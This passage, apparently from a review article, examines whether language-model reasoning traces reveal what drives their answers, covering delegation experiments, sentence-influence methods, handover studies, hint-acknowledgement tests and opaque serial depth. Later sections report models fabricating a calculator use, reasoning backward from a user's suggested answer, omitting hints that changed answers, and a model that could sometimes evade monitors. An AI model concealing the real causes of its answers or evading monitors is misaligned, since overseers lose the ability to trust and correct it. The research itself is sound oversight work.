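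In *Hermes*, Li, Goswami and colleagues (2026) tested whether delegation beats a single trace. A main agent and up to six subagents each had 8,000 tokens of context, for up to 56,000 in total. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model that isn't a reasoning model, first on successful examples from two stronger models, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and then by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct final answers.

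| Problems | One context of 8,000 tokens | Delegating, before training | Delegating, after training | One context of 56,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME and HMMT competitions | 37.1% | 16.2% | 47.3% | 41.8% |
| Synthetic, built to suit delegation | 50.7% | 26.8% | 74.0% | 59.7% |
| BeyondAIME | 24.8% | 12.2% | 38.5% | 31.1% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 36.2% | 18.2% | 44.0% | 40.3% |
| FrontierScience | 23.6% | 8.8% | 24.1% | 24.6% |

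Before training, the option to delegate roughly halved accuracy. After training, delegation beat the single long context on all four sets of maths problems but not on the science questions, which were unlike the training data. Without extra training, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 did at least as well with delegation as in one 8,000-token context.

The last column is a weak baseline because nobody had trained that model to use a long context. Li and colleagues also tested a version trained by reinforcement learning to reason in one context, but they trained it with only 8,000 tokens, and with 56,000 it did about as well as the untrained model. The experiment therefore shows that delegation can hurt a model before training and help it afterward. It doesn't show that delegation would beat a reasoning model trained to write one trace of the same total length. Aghajohari's team made that comparison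 for chunks.

A subagent's task also doesn't have to be a subtask. The main agent could ask for a fresh attempt at the whole problem, a different approach, a check of an earlier result, or the solution to a smaller problem. After training, the model split up competition problems much less often, though it kept splitting the synthetic ones, many of which combine independent problems. Much of the gain on the competition problems probably came from fresh attempts and checks. Someone checking a fresh attempt at the whole problem would be reading another ordinary trace.

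*Parason* (2026) reports a similar finding for reasoning that splits into parallel branches. Rewarding the model for running independent trials in parallel raised its accuracy, while rewarding it for running subtasks in parallel mainly made it faster.

Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, come closest to training a model to write good subtasks. Their agents can delegate to copies of themselves, which can delegate further. Every agent in the tree gets a reward of

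$$R = s + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

where $s$ is its success at its own task, $s_1$ to $s_n$ are the successes of the $n$ agents it delegated to, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. With $\lambda = 0.4$, an agent that succeeds and has two of its three helpers succeed gets $1 + 0.4 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \approx 1.27$. A vague brief that causes a helper to fail lowers the bonus. Averaging removes the incentive to send out extra tasks just to collect more reward, although an agent could still raise its average by delegating only easy ones.

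This reward requires each delegated task to be written down, so that something can judge whether the helper succeeded. In a crafting game, a program judged this. For questions about long documents, another language model did, so the judgement is only as reliable as that model.

Gandhi and colleagues report that agents trained this way solved crafting tasks much harder than those in training, delegating up to ten levels deep, and were up to 2.5 times faster than a single agent when the work could run in parallel. Crafting tasks divide naturally because each ingredient has its own recipe. The documents were at least 55,000 tokens long, so a single agent limited to 32,000 tokens during training couldn't read a whole one, and the document results therefore include no comparison with one agent reasoning continuously over the full text.

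### Where separation costs accuracy

Splitting the reasoning into parts did not hurt performance when the information passed between the parts was small and complete. The position in Towers of Hanoi is an extreme example. Competition maths seems to be another example, at least with 4,000 tokens of state, perhaps because a mathematical argument often needs only a few earlier results. Independent problems that someone has joined together are even easier to separate, because nothing has to pass between them until the end.

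Crosswords are harder because the solver has to remember the whole grid and every filled-in word. Aghajohari and colleagues chose them as a task where deleting old text should hurt performance. Without extra training, two larger reasoning models did about as well in chunks as in a single trace on 7×7 grids, but worse on 14×14 grids. The size of the state also mattered in maths. A model trained with chunks of 2,000 tokens and a state of 1,000 did better than the untrained model but worse than the version with larger chunks.

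The word problems in Bu's pipelines, by contrast, were short enough to copy in full, and accuracy fell because a stage didn't pass on the right sentence. A better instruction or another look at the problem recovered much of the lost accuracy, so the drop comes more from how people write the briefs than from the tasks.

Lower accuracy isn't always a loss for someone who cares about the reasoning. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) describes cases in which a model answered correctly when asked directly but couldn't supply the intermediate facts when it followed a correct decomposition. The paper suggests that the direct answers came from shortcuts, in which case the separate questions exposed answers the model couldn't support. In other cases, the decomposition helped a model that knew the facts but hadn't put them together. Some of the four points of accuracy that factored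 decomposition lost in 2023 could have come from unsupported answers like these, though nobody has measured how many.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues hoped that further training might remove the trade-off between accuracy and faithfulness. The training in *Hermes* and *The Markovian Thinker* made separate reasoning at least as accurate as a single trace on several kinds of maths problem. But both methods reward correct final answers, and neither group tested whether a person or another model could check the parts more easily. The methods also differ in how much a checker would gain. Each worker in Towers of Hanoi produces one move that anyone can verify, but a chunk in *The Markovian Thinker* can contain over a hundred uncited steps, and a subagent in *Hermes* may return a new attempt at the whole problem.

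## How much a step depends on the text before it

The argument's first premise, that any earlier text may shape a step, follows from the way models generate text. But the premise would also hold for a model that used only the last two lines, so it doesn't show how much the earlier text matters. To find out, researchers have intervened inside traces, and have stopped traces partway and given them to someone else to continue.

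Both kinds of experiment measure whether earlier text changes what comes after it, which doesn't establish what a step's premises are. A sentence can affect everything that follows without justifying any of it. A step can also have a premise that had little influence, because the model would have worked out the same thing anyway.

### Replacing one sentence

Bogdan and colleagues measured influence in three ways. They used 20 traces, averaging 144 sentences, from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model that DeepSeek trained to imitate its larger R1. The model solved each of the ten problems between 25% and 75% of the time, and half of the traces ended in a wrong answer.

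The main method is resampling, which means rewinding the model and letting it write on. Each of the 100 continuations from just before a sentence $S_i$ begins with some new sentence $T_i$ and ends in an answer. The researchers compared those answers with the answers from 100 continuations that kept $S_i$. Often the new sentence meant much the same as the old one, which shows little about what the old one contributed. They therefore counted only replacements with a different meaning, as judged by a small model that turns sentences into comparable lists of numbers. The importance of a sentence is

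$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\big\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

where $p(A)$ is the distribution of final answers when the sentence stays, and $p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)$ is the distribution when a sentence with a different meaning replaces it. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 if the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart.

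Suppose that in the counting example, 90% of the continuations that keep step 4 ("But that isn't what's asked, take it off again") end in 41 and 10% end in 47. Without step 4, suppose only 40% end in 41 and 60% end in 47. The importance of step 4 is then 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.1), or about 0.75. Step 2, which finds the six multiples of 15, could easily score close to 0, even though the 6 is a premise of "So 41" and step 4's instruction isn't. If the model wrote something else in place of step 2, it would probably count the multiples of 15 a line or two later and still reach 41.

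An older way to measure a sentence's importance is to interrupt the model right after it and make it answer at once. Calculations matter most by that measure, whereas plans and expressions of uncertainty matter most by resampling. The same pattern held in a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The measures differ because a calculation changes what the model can answer immediately, but an earlier plan may already have made the calculation inevitable.

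In one trace, a model is asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It reasons that each of the five digits corresponds to four binary digits, which makes 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110. The share of continuations that reach the right answer falls steadily between sentences 6 and 12, then jumps at sentence 13, where the model suggests converting the number to decimal first. Interrupting the model at that point doesn't reveal the jump, because it hasn't converted anything yet.

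These results probably overstate how much single sentences matter in a typical trace. Single sentences should change the outcome more often on problems the model solves about half the time than on problems it almost always solves or almost always fails. The researchers also left out everything after the model had settled on an answer, meaning that more than 98% of its continuations agreed. The estimates for calculations are noisy because the model tends to write the same calculation again, which leaves few different replacements to compare.

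The same continuations show how one sentence affects a particular later one. The researchers compared how often the later sentence, or one close to it in meaning, appeared with and without the earlier one. One problem asks how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs for the page numbers of a 488-page book. A plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of the later sentence "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39. Some effects were negative. Adding up a total for the 4s lowered by 0.22 the probability that the model would recheck the hundreds place, although having a total is no reason to skip the check.

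### Looking at where the model attends

A transformer draws on earlier text through attention. When the model processes a new token, each of its many attention heads assigns weights to the earlier tokens. Bogdan and colleagues averaged these weights for each pair of sentences, leaving out pairs close together, to see which distant sentences each head relied on.

Some attention heads spread their attention widely, while others, called receiver heads, repeatedly focused on a few earlier sentences. Receiver heads attended most to plans, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks, and very little to calculations. The 16 heads with the most concentrated attention tended to attend to the same sentences. The average correlation between pairs of these heads was 0.60, somewhat higher than the 0.45 for randomly chosen heads.

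To test whether receiver heads matter, the researchers disabled some of the model's 1,920 heads and had it solve 32 problems. The model was right 64% of the time with all its heads, 28% with 512 receiver heads disabled, and 37% with 512 other heads disabled, matched by layer as far as possible. When they disabled 256 heads instead, the gap was only four points and could easily have been chance. Receiver heads therefore seem somewhat more important than other heads, but disabling many of them does the model little harm.

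Attention also concentrates on certain sentences partly because of their position. An early sentence competes with fewer others for attention, while later sentences gain attention from being closer to the text that attends to them. The researchers acknowledge both effects and corrected for them only minimally, though their exploratory checks gave them no reason to think the effects invalidated the findings.

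### Blocking attention to a sentence

A head may attend to a sentence without affecting what the model writes. The third method therefore prevents every head from attending to one sentence and measures how much the model's predictions for each later token change. This isolates the sentence's direct effect, since the model can still read any later restatement of its result.

In the trace about binary digits, blocking attention revealed several long links:

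| Earlier sentence | Later sentence | Sentences apart |
|---|---|---|
| 12: doubt about the answer of 20 | 43: the new method gives 19 | 31 |
| 12: doubt about the answer of 20 | 66: the difference may come from leading zeros | 54 |
| 32: the decimal value is 419,430 | 46: a decision to recheck the calculation | 14 |
| 32: the decimal value is 419,430 | 59: the recheck seems correct | 27 |

A sentence can directly affect another one more than 50 sentences later, but the researchers picked the examples of this from a single trace to illustrate the method, and they don't report how influence declines with distance. They note that sentences tend to attend more to recent text. The evidence suggests many short links and a few long ones, which mostly go back to a plan, a doubt or a stated result, but twenty traces are too few to establish how typical this is.

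The three methods also agree only weakly. The effects of blocking attention correlated with the effects of resampling in 19 of the 20 traces, but the average correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The researchers consider this substantial because the methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. Even so, one method's result for a given pair of sentences is a weak predictor of another's. Blocking attention also puts the model in a situation it never encountered in training, which may itself cause some of the change in its predictions.

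The long links in the table do not necessarily connect a premise to a conclusion. Anyone can check the claim about leading zeros by writing the first digit in binary, without having read the doubt in sentence 12. Sentence 13, which suggests converting to decimal, is the most influential in the trace, but it is not a premise of the result it led to. To check that 419,430 has 19 binary digits, you only need to know that it lies between $2^{18}$ and $2^{19}$, so a premise graph would leave sentence 13 out.

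### Handing the work to another person

Someone who takes over a piece of reasoning partway can't use what the previous person left unwritten. Between September and November 2018, Ought helped run an experiment in which people took over reasoning in this way. The 103 volunteer programmers worked on problems from Project Euler, a website whose problems require both mathematical insight and working code. One example asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers.

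Each player had ten minutes. The first player received only the problem and started writing notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. After ten minutes, the next player, who had not seen any of the work before then, took over both. This continued until someone found the right answer, which the website could confirm. The players started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them, and solved four.

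The organisers concluded only that relays of inexperienced players were probably less efficient than one person working alone. They thought that one of their players would need between 20 and 90 minutes per problem alone, so 48 hours would have been enough for one person to solve at least 32. But the relay players spent an average of only 72 minutes on each problem, and 15 of the 40 problems had chains of five people or fewer, so some attempts may have failed for lack of time. The players were also new to this way of working, and there was no comparison group solving the same problems alone.

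On one problem, players built on each other's work and found the answer in three attempts. Another problem went through 13 attempts and ended with an answer that was off by about one part in a hundred million. The longest chain had 41 players, who made substantial progress but never found a line of code that wrongly set the first digit of a number to "False". They probably missed it because a player had to understand a large program and a complicated problem before the line looked wrong, and ten minutes wasn't long enough for that.

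One player later reported making the most progress when a handover came with a clear next step. For a problem about prime numbers, the players needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and a player could write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest. For other problems, this player opened ten pages of notes on everything people had tried, with no clear next step, and sometimes needed the full ten minutes just to read them. The player found it especially helpful when earlier players had split the work into self-contained problems, but said this wasn't always possible, because finding a bug often requires understanding both the problem and the code.

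The players adapted by marking their notes with square brackets and strikethrough, so the next person could see what to read and what to skip. On one problem, several players spent their turns tidying the document and writing down next steps instead of working on the solution.

A model writing a trace can process the whole text in seconds, which these players could not. The players, however, were all writing for a successor, an advantage that the reader of a trace doesn't have. Their experience suggests that the work that is easy to hand over is work someone has already turned into a question.

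### Handing a trace to another model

Researchers have run similar relays with language models, where it is easy to test thousands of handovers. In all these studies, the receiving model sees the original question and all the text up to the cut, so the studies test whether the written text is enough to continue from, not whether a segment can stand alone. A receiver that gets the right answer may have built on the reasoning, found the answer written in the trace, or solved the problem without help.

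Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Relay*, had two models write solutions to 5,000 problems from MATH and two smaller models finish them. They cut each solution at three points, according to how predictable the text was to the model that wrote it. Every token has a probability, and the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities measures how much surprise the text has contained so far. The cuts fall where the sum reaches 25%, 50% and 75% of its final value. (The condition printed in the paper has its inequality the wrong way round and would cut every solution after the first token, but the accuracies suggest that the researchers used the version they intended.)

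| Model that finished the solution | Model that started it | No handover | Cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-3-4B | 36.3% | 41.8% | 49.9% | 55.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B | 47.8% | 43.6% | 53.2% | 63.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Llama-3.1-70B | 36.3% | 36.2% | 38.5% | 42.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | 47.8% | 42.2% | 46.3% | 50.1% |

The "No handover" column shows how often the smaller model solved the problems alone. On their own, Gemma-3-4B solved 68.1% and Llama-3.1-70B solved 60.8%, so no combination did as well as the model that started the solution.

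Llama-3.1-8B scored four to six points lower when it had to continue from the first quarter of a stronger model's solution than when it solved the problem on its own. Longer beginnings gave better results, but the study doesn't show why, because a longer beginning is also more likely to contain the answer.

Lu and colleagues conclude that handovers work better within a family of models, such as from one Gemma to another, but their figures don't clearly support this. With Llama-3.1-70B's solutions cut at 75%, Gemma-3-1B gained 5.7 points and Llama-3.1-8B gained only 2.3. None of the four models is a reasoning model, and their solutions were probably much tidier than long traces.

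### Distracting and guiding a reasoning model

Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested 15 open reasoning models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters on maths and coding problems. In one test, which resembles the interventions in a single trace, they took a problem that a model could solve and cut its trace partway through. They then inserted the opening fifth of a trace that the same model had written for a different problem, and the model continued. If it stayed on the inserted problem, it would get the original one wrong, so its accuracy measures how well it recovers.

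In the other test, they chose problems that a model had solved at most once in eight attempts, and started its trace with the first 20% to 80% of a stronger model's trace. The table gives maths results for five of the models. The recovery figures come from problems that all 15 models had solved eight times out of eight, and the guidance figures come from problems that were hard for all ten models that took this test.

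| Model | Benchmark problems solved alone | Recovered from a distraction | Solved with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6% | 33.4% | not tested |
| QwQ-32B | 80.5% | 79.7% | not tested |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 72.3% | 69.8% | 9.2% |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3% | 29.3% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9% | 98.4% | 6.1% |

On average, the models recovered 74.9% of the time on these maths problems and 59.1% on the equivalent coding problems. So a passage logically unrelated to the question made the models fail about a quarter of the maths problems they otherwise always solved. The model that did best on its own was among the worst at recovering, while one of the smallest almost always recovered.

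Distractions did the most damage at the very start of the trace. This is odd because models usually begin by restating the question, so they have no work to lose yet. Li and Goyal therefore repeated the test but kept the first paragraph of the original trace. Recovery rose above 83.5% for every model except AM-Thinking-32B and LIMO-32B, which also improved but stayed below 60%. The restatement influenced the models' reasoning even though the question was already in the prompt, perhaps by making clear which problem the rest of the text was about.

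Training affects how much a model relies on the text just before it. Li and Goyal found that small models trained to imitate traces from AM-Thinking-32B recovered less often than those trained to imitate QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B, although every training trace was correct. Further training with reinforcement learning closed the gap. They suggest this is because models that only imitate successful traces never see reasoning go wrong and then recover. Results from one model may therefore not carry over to another.

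Models did worse on the guidance test. On maths, no model solved more than 9.2% of the problems that were hard for all of them. Success rates were 20% to 35% on problems chosen separately for each model, but these include problems that the model had already solved once in eight unaided attempts. On average, 18.6% of the guiding passages already contained the correct answer, but even then the models often failed to recognise it, rejected it and went off in a wrong direction. Guidance helped more in coding, where most models solved between 20% and 50% of the problems.

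### Following a complete trace

If receivers get the whole trace, they usually arrive at the same answer as the model that wrote it. Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2025), in *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought Reasoning through Reusability and Verifiability*, gave traces from four models to ten smaller ones. They defined verifiability as the share of questions on which the receiver gives the same answer as the writer. Their reusability score covers only questions that the writer answered correctly:

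$$R = 100 \times \frac{|Q_{\text{helped}}| + |Q_{\text{harmed}}|}{|Q_{\text{correct}}|}$$

$Q_{\text{correct}}$ is the set of questions the writer answers correctly. Within it, $Q_{\text{helped}}$ contains the questions the receiver gets wrong alone but right with the trace. $Q_{\text{harmed}}$ contains those it gets right alone but wrong after reading a version of the trace that the writer deliberately corrupted. Suppose the writer answers 100 questions correctly and the receiver alone answers 40 of them correctly. If the receiver gets 45 of the other 60 right with the trace, and gets 20 of the 40 wrong with the corrupted version, the score is 65.

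Average reusability ranged from 66 to 84 on the GSM8K word problems, depending on the writer, and from 32 to 44 on multiple-choice questions about science and common sense. The score rises whether receivers follow good or bad reasoning, so it measures how persuasive a trace is. It also doesn't distinguish a receiver that worked through the argument from one that only read the last line.

A revised version of the study reports the two effects separately for seven larger receivers, with up to 70 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a trace corrected 73% of the receivers' own errors on average, while a corrupted trace overturned 49% of their correct answers. The second figure may be too low, because DeepSeek-R1, one of the four writers, often declined to corrupt its reasoning and returned a correct trace. The results were similar on new questions that weren't in any model's training data. Receivers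 that lose about half of their correct answers this way aren't checking the corrupted traces very well, even though they can see the whole argument.

### Separating copying from continuing

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, studied why handovers succeed. Three stronger models wrote traces for problems from the benchmarks AIME, MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions that require a lot of knowledge) and ZebraLogic (puzzles about working out who owns what from a list of clues). Four weaker models then received the first tenth of each trace, the first two tenths, and so on. At every stage, each receiver answered once immediately from the text provided and once with the chance to reason further first.

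With the complete trace, the receivers were almost as accurate as the writers, within half a point on AIME and MMLU-Pro and within four points on ZebraLogic. On AIME this is a big improvement, since the receivers alone solved 16% to 46% of the problems and the writers solved 70% to 84%.

When the receivers had to answer AIME problems immediately, their success came mostly from copying. In 94.5% of the cases where a receiver eventually got the right answer, it first did so at or after the point where the answer appeared in the trace. When receivers could reason further, they first succeeded before that point in 88.1% of cases. The researchers located the answer by searching the trace for the right number. Because AIME answers are integers from 0 to 999, a number like 12 could appear early by coincidence, which would overstate copying when receivers answered immediately and understate continued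 reasoning when they could reason further.

The 88.1% doesn't show that the trace helped, because a receiver that can solve a problem alone will also succeed before the answer appears in the trace. On MMLU-Pro, receivers often chose the right option before the trace had stated it, even when they had to answer immediately, and they differed in accuracy before they had seen any of the trace. This suggests that they were relying on their own knowledge. On ZebraLogic, the solution has many parts. When receivers first got the whole solution right, those that could reason further had seen 38% of the parts on average, compared with 83% for those that had to answer immediately. The receivers that could reason further seem to have worked out the rest from partial results.

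The best evidence that receivers build on a trace comes from 494 AIME cases in which the receiver failed without the trace but succeeded with part of it, before the answer appeared. Cheng and colleagues had a language model label what that part provided. In 235 cases it was an approach, such as a useful equation or a way of splitting the problem into cases, and in 234 it was concrete progress, such as an intermediate result; 25 were mixed or unclear. The researchers agreed with 42 of the 50 labels they checked by hand. In Bogdan's experiments, plans mattered more than calculations for the model that wrote the trace, but a receiver that takes over partway seems to benefit from both.

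These findings seem to conflict with the low success rates in the guidance test, where models rarely used a stronger model's reasoning. The results differ partly because Li and Goyal tested only problems that a model almost never solved, whereas Cheng and colleagues also included problems the receiving models could solve. Li and Goyal also never gave a model more than 80% of the guiding trace, so the model always had some reasoning left to do.

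Even the 494 cases don't show which steps a receiver needed. Each portion added a tenth of the trace, which would be about 47 steps at the average length Belkhiter's team found for AIME problems, and the receiver could also see all the earlier portions. A receiver that succeeds after the fourth portion might have used one equation from the first.

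## How much of the reasoning is never written down

Other models can often finish a trace that they didn't write, so the text must contain much of what the remaining steps need. It may still leave out a lot of what shaped the existing steps, which is the argument's second premise. A trace can omit a premise or a cause, and the two omissions create different problems for a checker.

A missing premise is a fact needed to justify a step but not stated in the trace. In the counting example, one such premise is that a number divisible by both 3 and 5 is divisible by 15. A competent reader can supply such a premise without knowing anything about the model.

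A missing cause is something that led the model to write a step but that the trace leaves out or misdescribes. Suppose the model had seen the question in training, remembered that the answer was 41, and then wrote five steps leading to it. Each step would be as well justified as if the model had calculated the answer, and knowing more arithmetic wouldn't help a reader discover that it hadn't. Someone would have to look inside the model, or change its input and see what happened.

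Ramanujan solved a puzzle about a house number using a continued fraction that came to him in a flash of insight. Anyone can check the house number, but he couldn't say where the continued fraction came from, so the cause of that step is missing.

### An addition traced inside a model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. Neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers built a more readable stand-in for the model from units called features, which often respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 6. They then worked out which features contributed to the answer.

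Researchers found that a language model adding 36 and 59 ran two calculations side by side. One was approximate and added something near 36 to something near 60 to get a total near 92. The other dealt only with the last digits, using the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. The model also used this memorised fact in a citation, to work out a journal's year of publication from its volume number. When the researchers replaced "6 + 9" with "9 + 9" inside the model, its prediction for the year changed from 1995 to 1998.

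When asked how it got 95, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The traced calculation involved no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process.

The model gave this account only after it had answered, so the account isn't a trace. But a trace also contains sums that the model works out between one token and the next, such as the 47 in step 3, without describing how the model does them. The account has no missing premises and justifies 95 well, but it is a false description of what the model did.

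The researchers also compared Claude's written reasoning with its internal features in three traces. In one, Claude wrote that it took the square root of 64 to find the square root of 0.64, and the features showed that it did. The other two required the cosine of 23,423, which Claude can't calculate directly. In the first, Claude claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the researchers found no sign of any calculation. In the second, a user had told Claude that the final answer was 4. Claude was going to multiply the cosine by 5, so it worked backwards from 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, Claude's reasoning changed to arrive at the new number.

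These cases show that a model's written reasons can match or differ from the actual causes, but not how often each happens. Lindsey and colleagues get a satisfying picture of the model's computation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they published the successes. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) takes a step towards automating the comparison between written reasons and actual causes. It reports that a model's internal states and its text develop more similarly when the trace is faithful, particularly near the end.

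### Hints that change the answer

Researchers can also test for causes missing from the trace without looking inside the model. They ask a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, and keep the cases where the model switches to that option. The hint presumably caused the switch, so they check whether the trace mentions it.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025), the best-known experiment of this kind, put six kinds of hint into questions from MMLU, which covers academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting it to save space.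 When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, they acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions, using hints that all pointed to a wrong answer. Five of the six kinds of hint added text to the question. With these, the models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 of 29,880 attempts. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each of the resulting traces presented the hint as something the answer depended on, and found that 69.7% did. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little to do with model size.

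Young also used a second method, which searched for telltale words and passed unclear cases to a panel of three other models. The two methods disagreed most about the hints that appeal to authority or consistency:

| What the hint tells the model | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
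| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question list this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor probably comes from traces that mention the professor's opinion without treating it as a reason. (Young also tested a sixth hint, which moved the wrong answer to the first position, but it changed too few answers to include.)

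DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate in Young's study was 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a different standard for what counts as acknowledgement. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) got 59% for R1 on MMLU questions, compared with 7% for a non-reasoning DeepSeek model. Reasoning models therefore seem to reveal more than their predecessors, but the measured rates depend heavily on the wording of the hints and on the judge.

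Young's rates may also be somewhat too low, because the study compared one run without the hint to one run with it. A model undecided between two options could switch to the hinted one for unrelated reasons, and a trace that didn't mention the hint would then be accurate.

People who see only the final answer learn much less, since a rough keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers. Young concludes that models suppress what they know about the hint, but the prompt told them to select exactly one answer, which gave them little reason to explain their choice.

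Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the whole approach. A transformer's computation is spread across many parts working at once, so any readable account of it has to leave things out. They argue that a trace that doesn't mention the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. (They mean that it omits a cause, which is a separate matter from omitting a premise.)

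To test this, they generated many traces for each question from three small models and estimated how often at least one trace in a group would mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion and groups had 16 traces, the figure was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. When hints were hidden in tags or in marks beside the options, larger groups made little difference. Even the 90% doesn't mean that a single trace is likely to mention the hint. If each trace had a one-in-ten chance of mentioning it, about 80% of groups of 16 would include one that did. An overseer usually has only one trace, which at that rate would leave out the hint nine times out of ten.

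Stronger evidence is that some traces that never mentioned the hint still transmitted part of its effect on the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes this route through the trace from a direct route from the prompt to the answer, where the hint changes the answer but barely changes the trace. A hint that works through the trace should leave something in the text that a checker can examine, such as a weak argument against the right option.

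### How much a model can do between written tokens

A model that doesn't mention a hint in its chain of thought leaves out little. It would matter more if a model could carry out a long argument without writing any of it down.

Models can make short inferences without writing down the intermediate steps. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin" without writing "Texas". Inside the model, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The model also used a direct link from Dallas to Austin alongside this two-step inference. Planning can go unwritten too. When the first line of a rhyming couplet ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit", a candidate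 rhyme, were active before the model wrote the second line.

A transformer's design limits how many steps of reasoning it can do one after another without writing anything down. It processes text through a fixed sequence of layers, and it can't send a result from a late layer back to an early one except by writing a token and reading it again. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this limit as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of operations, each depending on the one before, that a model can carry out between one readable point and the next. Operations that can happen at the same time count once. Adding four numbers, for example, has a depth of two, because the model can add two pairs at once and then add the two sums.

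For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, the depth is at most

$$11{,}322 + 20 \log_2 T$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum length this comes to 11,662, and doubling the text adds only 20. The limit for Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model in their calculations, is 4,490. These are elementary operations such as additions and multiplications, so they amount to far fewer steps of reasoning.

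Depth limits only the work that has to happen in order. In the counting example, a model could work out the 33, the 20 and the 6 in parallel and combine them, so it could plausibly reach 41 without writing anything. An argument of fifty steps, each needing the result of the previous one, would be much harder to complete without writing. For long sequential problems, a standard transformer should have to write some of the work in its trace.

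Depth also only sets an upper limit on how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down, and doesn't show how much it actually does. Measuring that requires comparing accuracy with and without written reasoning. In the 2023 experiment by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, the model lost only about six points of accuracy when it answered without written reasoning. Most of those questions evidently didn't need a written argument, but they were much simpler than what reasoning models handle now. Removing a trace after a hint is even less informative. When Zaman and Srivastava replaced traces with three dots, the model often still gave the hinted answer, but it could have copied it from the hint.

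Newer designs can greatly raise the limit on unwritten reasoning. DiffusionGemma revises a passage over several rounds instead of writing one token at a time. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that DiffusionGemma's depth could be 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if people can't read the intermediate versions, but only 1.1 times if they can.

In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) count text as a readable point if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that humans can understand, and nobody has since added new kinds of output or changed the type of data the text represents. By this measure, opaque serial depth has grown slowly across open-weight models in recent years. But the rule does not, by design, account for ordinary later training, including reinforcement learning that makes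 a trace hard to read in practice. A model can therefore have a low depth and still write a trace from which people learn little.

### What developers and researchers said in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra's traces are less useful for monitoring than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its trace and is less likely to include incriminating information. It could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors, although mostly in tests where it was told to try. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text. OpenAI still wants to preserve traces for monitoring, but concludes that auditors also need other methods.

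Astra's design also caused concern because it uses looped transformers, which run text through some of the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. OpenAI's chief scientist responded that the depth of its current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could follow how a model reasons.

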